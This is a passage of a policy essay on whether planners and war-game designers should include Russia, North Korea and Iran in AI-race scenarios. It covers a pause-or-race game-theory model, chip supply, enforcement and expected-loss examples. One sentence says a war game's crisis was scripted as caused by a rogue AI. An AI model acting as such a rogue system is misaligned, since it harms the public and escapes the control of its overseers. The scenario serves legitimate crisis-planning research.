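It is also hard to find someone who can play Russia well. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, notes that human teams playing an adversary are expensive and depend on the availability and biases of individual analysts. The institute therefore tried an AI adversary in a game about a conflict between Russia and NATO in the Arctic. One test was whether experts would find the AI's behaviour realistic. An AI that passes may only be doing what Western experts already expect of Russia, and a move that Russia would really make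 could count against the AI if it surprised them.

### Why game results are weak evidence

War games are better at revealing questions than at predicting what governments will do. Smith and colleagues used theirs to find out what information and plans officials would want in a crisis. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. The researchers had decided in advance that a rogue AI was responsible for the crisis, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs.

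Four runs are also very few. If all four had ended the same way, up to 53 percent of future runs could still end differently, at 95 percent confidence. With 43 identical endings, that upper limit would fall to 7 percent. Both limits would apply only to future games with similar players, who know that nobody will die if they choose badly.

A war game cannot show what a missing player would have done, which is the biggest problem with using games to judge spoiler states. If nobody plays Russia, players can reach a US–China deal without Russian objections, and the organisers don't learn whether Russia could have stopped it.

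Designers could test this by running the same scenario several times with a Russian player and several times without one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* (2025) contains ready-made crises involving Russia and North Korea, which anyone may adapt for non-commercial use if they credit the source.

### Who has to sign an agreement

An agreement to slow or limit AI has to include the countries that could otherwise build it. According to the MUFG figures, the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced chips, the memory used with them or the machines used to make them, so their cooperation would keep new chips away from any country that refused to sign. Russia, North Korea and Iran are not among the main holders of computing power or the main suppliers of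 chips and chipmaking equipment.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to work out when self-interest would lead two rival states to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses or races. A state that wins after pausing is safe, but one that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone.

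A safe win is worth 1 in the model, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs C, which may be greater than 1. Suppose that the leader pauses. The state behind has a probability p₁ of winning if it pauses too, and a higher probability p₂ if it races. It should pause if

0.15 × p₂ × (1 + C) > (p₂ − p₁) × W

The right side is what it gains from a better chance of winning. The left side is the extra risk of catastrophe, multiplied by what it would lose in one, including the value of a win.

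Both states pause when C is high enough, and both race when C is low and they are nearly level. In between, each state would in some cases pause if it trusted the other to do the same. But if one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

The paper does not apply its model to Russia, but the model is easy to extend to a state that is very far behind. The table uses the settings from one of the paper's examples, in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The gap is an abstract measure of the leader's advantage.

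| Gap | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance if it races alone | Chance that its racing causes a catastrophe | C needed before it will pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 12% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 6% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.003% | 4.2 |

A state far behind will agree to stop only if it fears catastrophe much more than an equal rival would have to, but its refusal hardly matters because it has almost no chance of winning. On this reasoning, the United States and China could sign an agreement without Russia. Roussel and colleagues similarly defend their choice of two players on the grounds that few countries have the necessary compute and talent. They also expect that more players would leave less room for a stable pause.

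The model has two relevant limits. It treats the race as a single decision, so the trailing state never gets time to catch up while the leaders wait. It also assumes that a state that refuses can do harm only by winning with an unsafe AI, but Russia, North Korea and Iran would be more likely to cause trouble in other ways.

### What a state that refuses could do

A state outside the agreement could host data centres for companies that wanted to avoid the limits. It would need chips, though, and the main suppliers would be in countries that had signed or were cooperating. Russia's Sber reportedly obtained about 9,000 chips in three years. If a banned training run needed 200,000 chips, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year, 9,000 chips would be enough after a little under three years. Russia would therefore pose little threat to a short pause, but a ten-year pause would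 have to limit research as well as chips.

Russia could also shelter developers. A few researchers from a leading laboratory would bring their knowledge, which is much easier to move than a data centre. Most would probably rather live in California than Moscow, even during a pause, and they would have far fewer chips to work with in Russia. But an agreement that put thousands of AI researchers out of work would give Russia more people to recruit. A sensible agreement would pay those researchers to work on safety or other research at home.

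Unlike North Korea and Iran, Russia can also veto resolutions in the UN Security Council. Countries can sign a treaty without the Council's approval, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Russia could block such sanctions against a country that hosted banned data centres, as it blocked the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea. The United States and China could still enforce an AI agreement outside the UN, with their own sanctions and export controls.

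Published proposals differ on how harshly a country that refused limits on AI should be treated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under a draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Coalition members would first use measures such as sanctions against a state that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage or attack its AI facilities, even if that state had never signed the agreement.

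Force is a believable last resort against Iran, which has been bombed repeatedly since June 2025, but much less so against Russia or North Korea. Threatening it could also backfire, because a government that expected to be attacked for refusing to sign an agreement would have another reason to get nuclear weapons first.

A smaller agreement might avoid some of these difficulties. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Military and civilian AI are so similar, they argue, that inspectors would have to look into states' military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to distinguish military systems from civilian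 ones, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks.

Companies would join the cartel partly to keep their access to profitable markets. Russian companies have already lost access to many of these markets, so the cartel would have little leverage over Russia. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, discusses using rewards such as shared technology to discourage attacks on AI projects. Reliable access to foreign models might appeal to Moscow, given Putin's worry that someone could switch them off. Russia might instead ask for an end to sanctions or for concessions over Ukraine, and Washington would then have to decide how much Russia's agreement was worth.

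The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a treaty can survive even if some states refuse to take part. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world still has only nine nuclear-armed states. Refusals would be more dangerous under an agreement on superintelligence if a single system could cause a global catastrophe, but few countries would be able to build one.

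### Arguments for and against including them

The simplest argument for leaving out Russia, North Korea and Iran is that any particular disruption by them is unlikely. Including them also complicates the plot: if each makes one yes-or-no decision, the writer has eight combinations to consider. In a two-hour game with ten players, each player has an average of 12 minutes to speak. Adding three players would reduce this to about nine minutes, and most of the lost time would come from the people playing the countries and companies that build advanced AI.

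Threat inflation is a more serious objection. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built many more missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach America. An exaggerated Russian or North Korean AI threat could be just as useful to people who want a larger military budget, or to a company that wants an excuse to reject limits on its work.

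One argument for including these states is that a government cannot choose how the AI race will go. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however the race goes. A planner with that aim has to ask which countries could cause a disaster, as well as which could win the race. The political scientist James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, expects the United States to remain vulnerable to nuclear attack even after AGI, so Russia and North Korea would still be among the countries that could cause one.

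Fearon is more worried, however, that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. If he is right, a plan built around three hostile governments could miss attackers who belong to none of them. Many useful precautions work against both kinds of attacker and don't require a planner to name a state. The players in the Los Angeles scenario, for example, wanted to harden critical infrastructure and isolate compromised data centres whoever was responsible.

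### A test for inclusion

A planner should start with the decision to be made and include a state if something it might plausibly do would change that decision. A company deciding how to protect its model weights already has to defend them against Chinese hackers, so adding North Korea would not change the level of security it needs. But North Korea might demand a ransom for a stolen model, which China would be unlikely to do, so North Korea belongs in the company's plan for responding to a theft.

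Suppose a company wants to build a $50 billion campus that will hold a tenth of its compute, and one possible site is within range of Iranian drones. The company thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that an attack would destroy a campus there. The chance of losing it within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. On average, the company would lose about 1.4 percent of its compute.

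A forecaster can ignore a loss of that size. If the company's compute triples every year, losing a tenth of it sets the company back by about 35 days. The chance of such a loss is 14 percent, so the expected delay is about five days, far less than the uncertainty in any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

Although the forecast can leave Iran out, the same figures could change where the company builds. A 14 percent chance of losing $50 billion is an average loss of about $7 billion, so the exposed site would have to save the company at least that much through cheaper energy or subsidies. If an attack would destroy only a fifth of the campus's value, the average loss falls to $1.4 billion, and the exposed site might well be the better choice.

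A nuclear crisis is different because the deaths it could cause matter far more than its average effect on the AI race. Suppose the chance of a nuclear crisis with Russia over American AI is 0.5 percent a year. It would probably not happen in three years, and a writer could reasonably leave it out of the main story. But suppose also that using AI to track Russian submarines, without talking to Moscow first, would add a one in 1,000 chance of a war that killed 10 million people. That added risk amounts to 10,000 deaths on average. A president should want to know this before approving the system, and might decide to open talks first.

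Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can make almost any danger look important, so the planner should also be able to explain how the crisis would start, what the other state would want, and which decision in Washington would make it less likely. The submarine example meets these conditions, but a Russian nuclear strike in response to an ordinary new chatbot does not, because nobody can say why Moscow would risk its own destruction over one.

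War-game designers who want to find out how players would handle such a crisis have to put it into some of their games deliberately. At 0.5 percent a year, it would occur by chance about once in every 67 games that each covered three years, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising had seen only 43 games in all.
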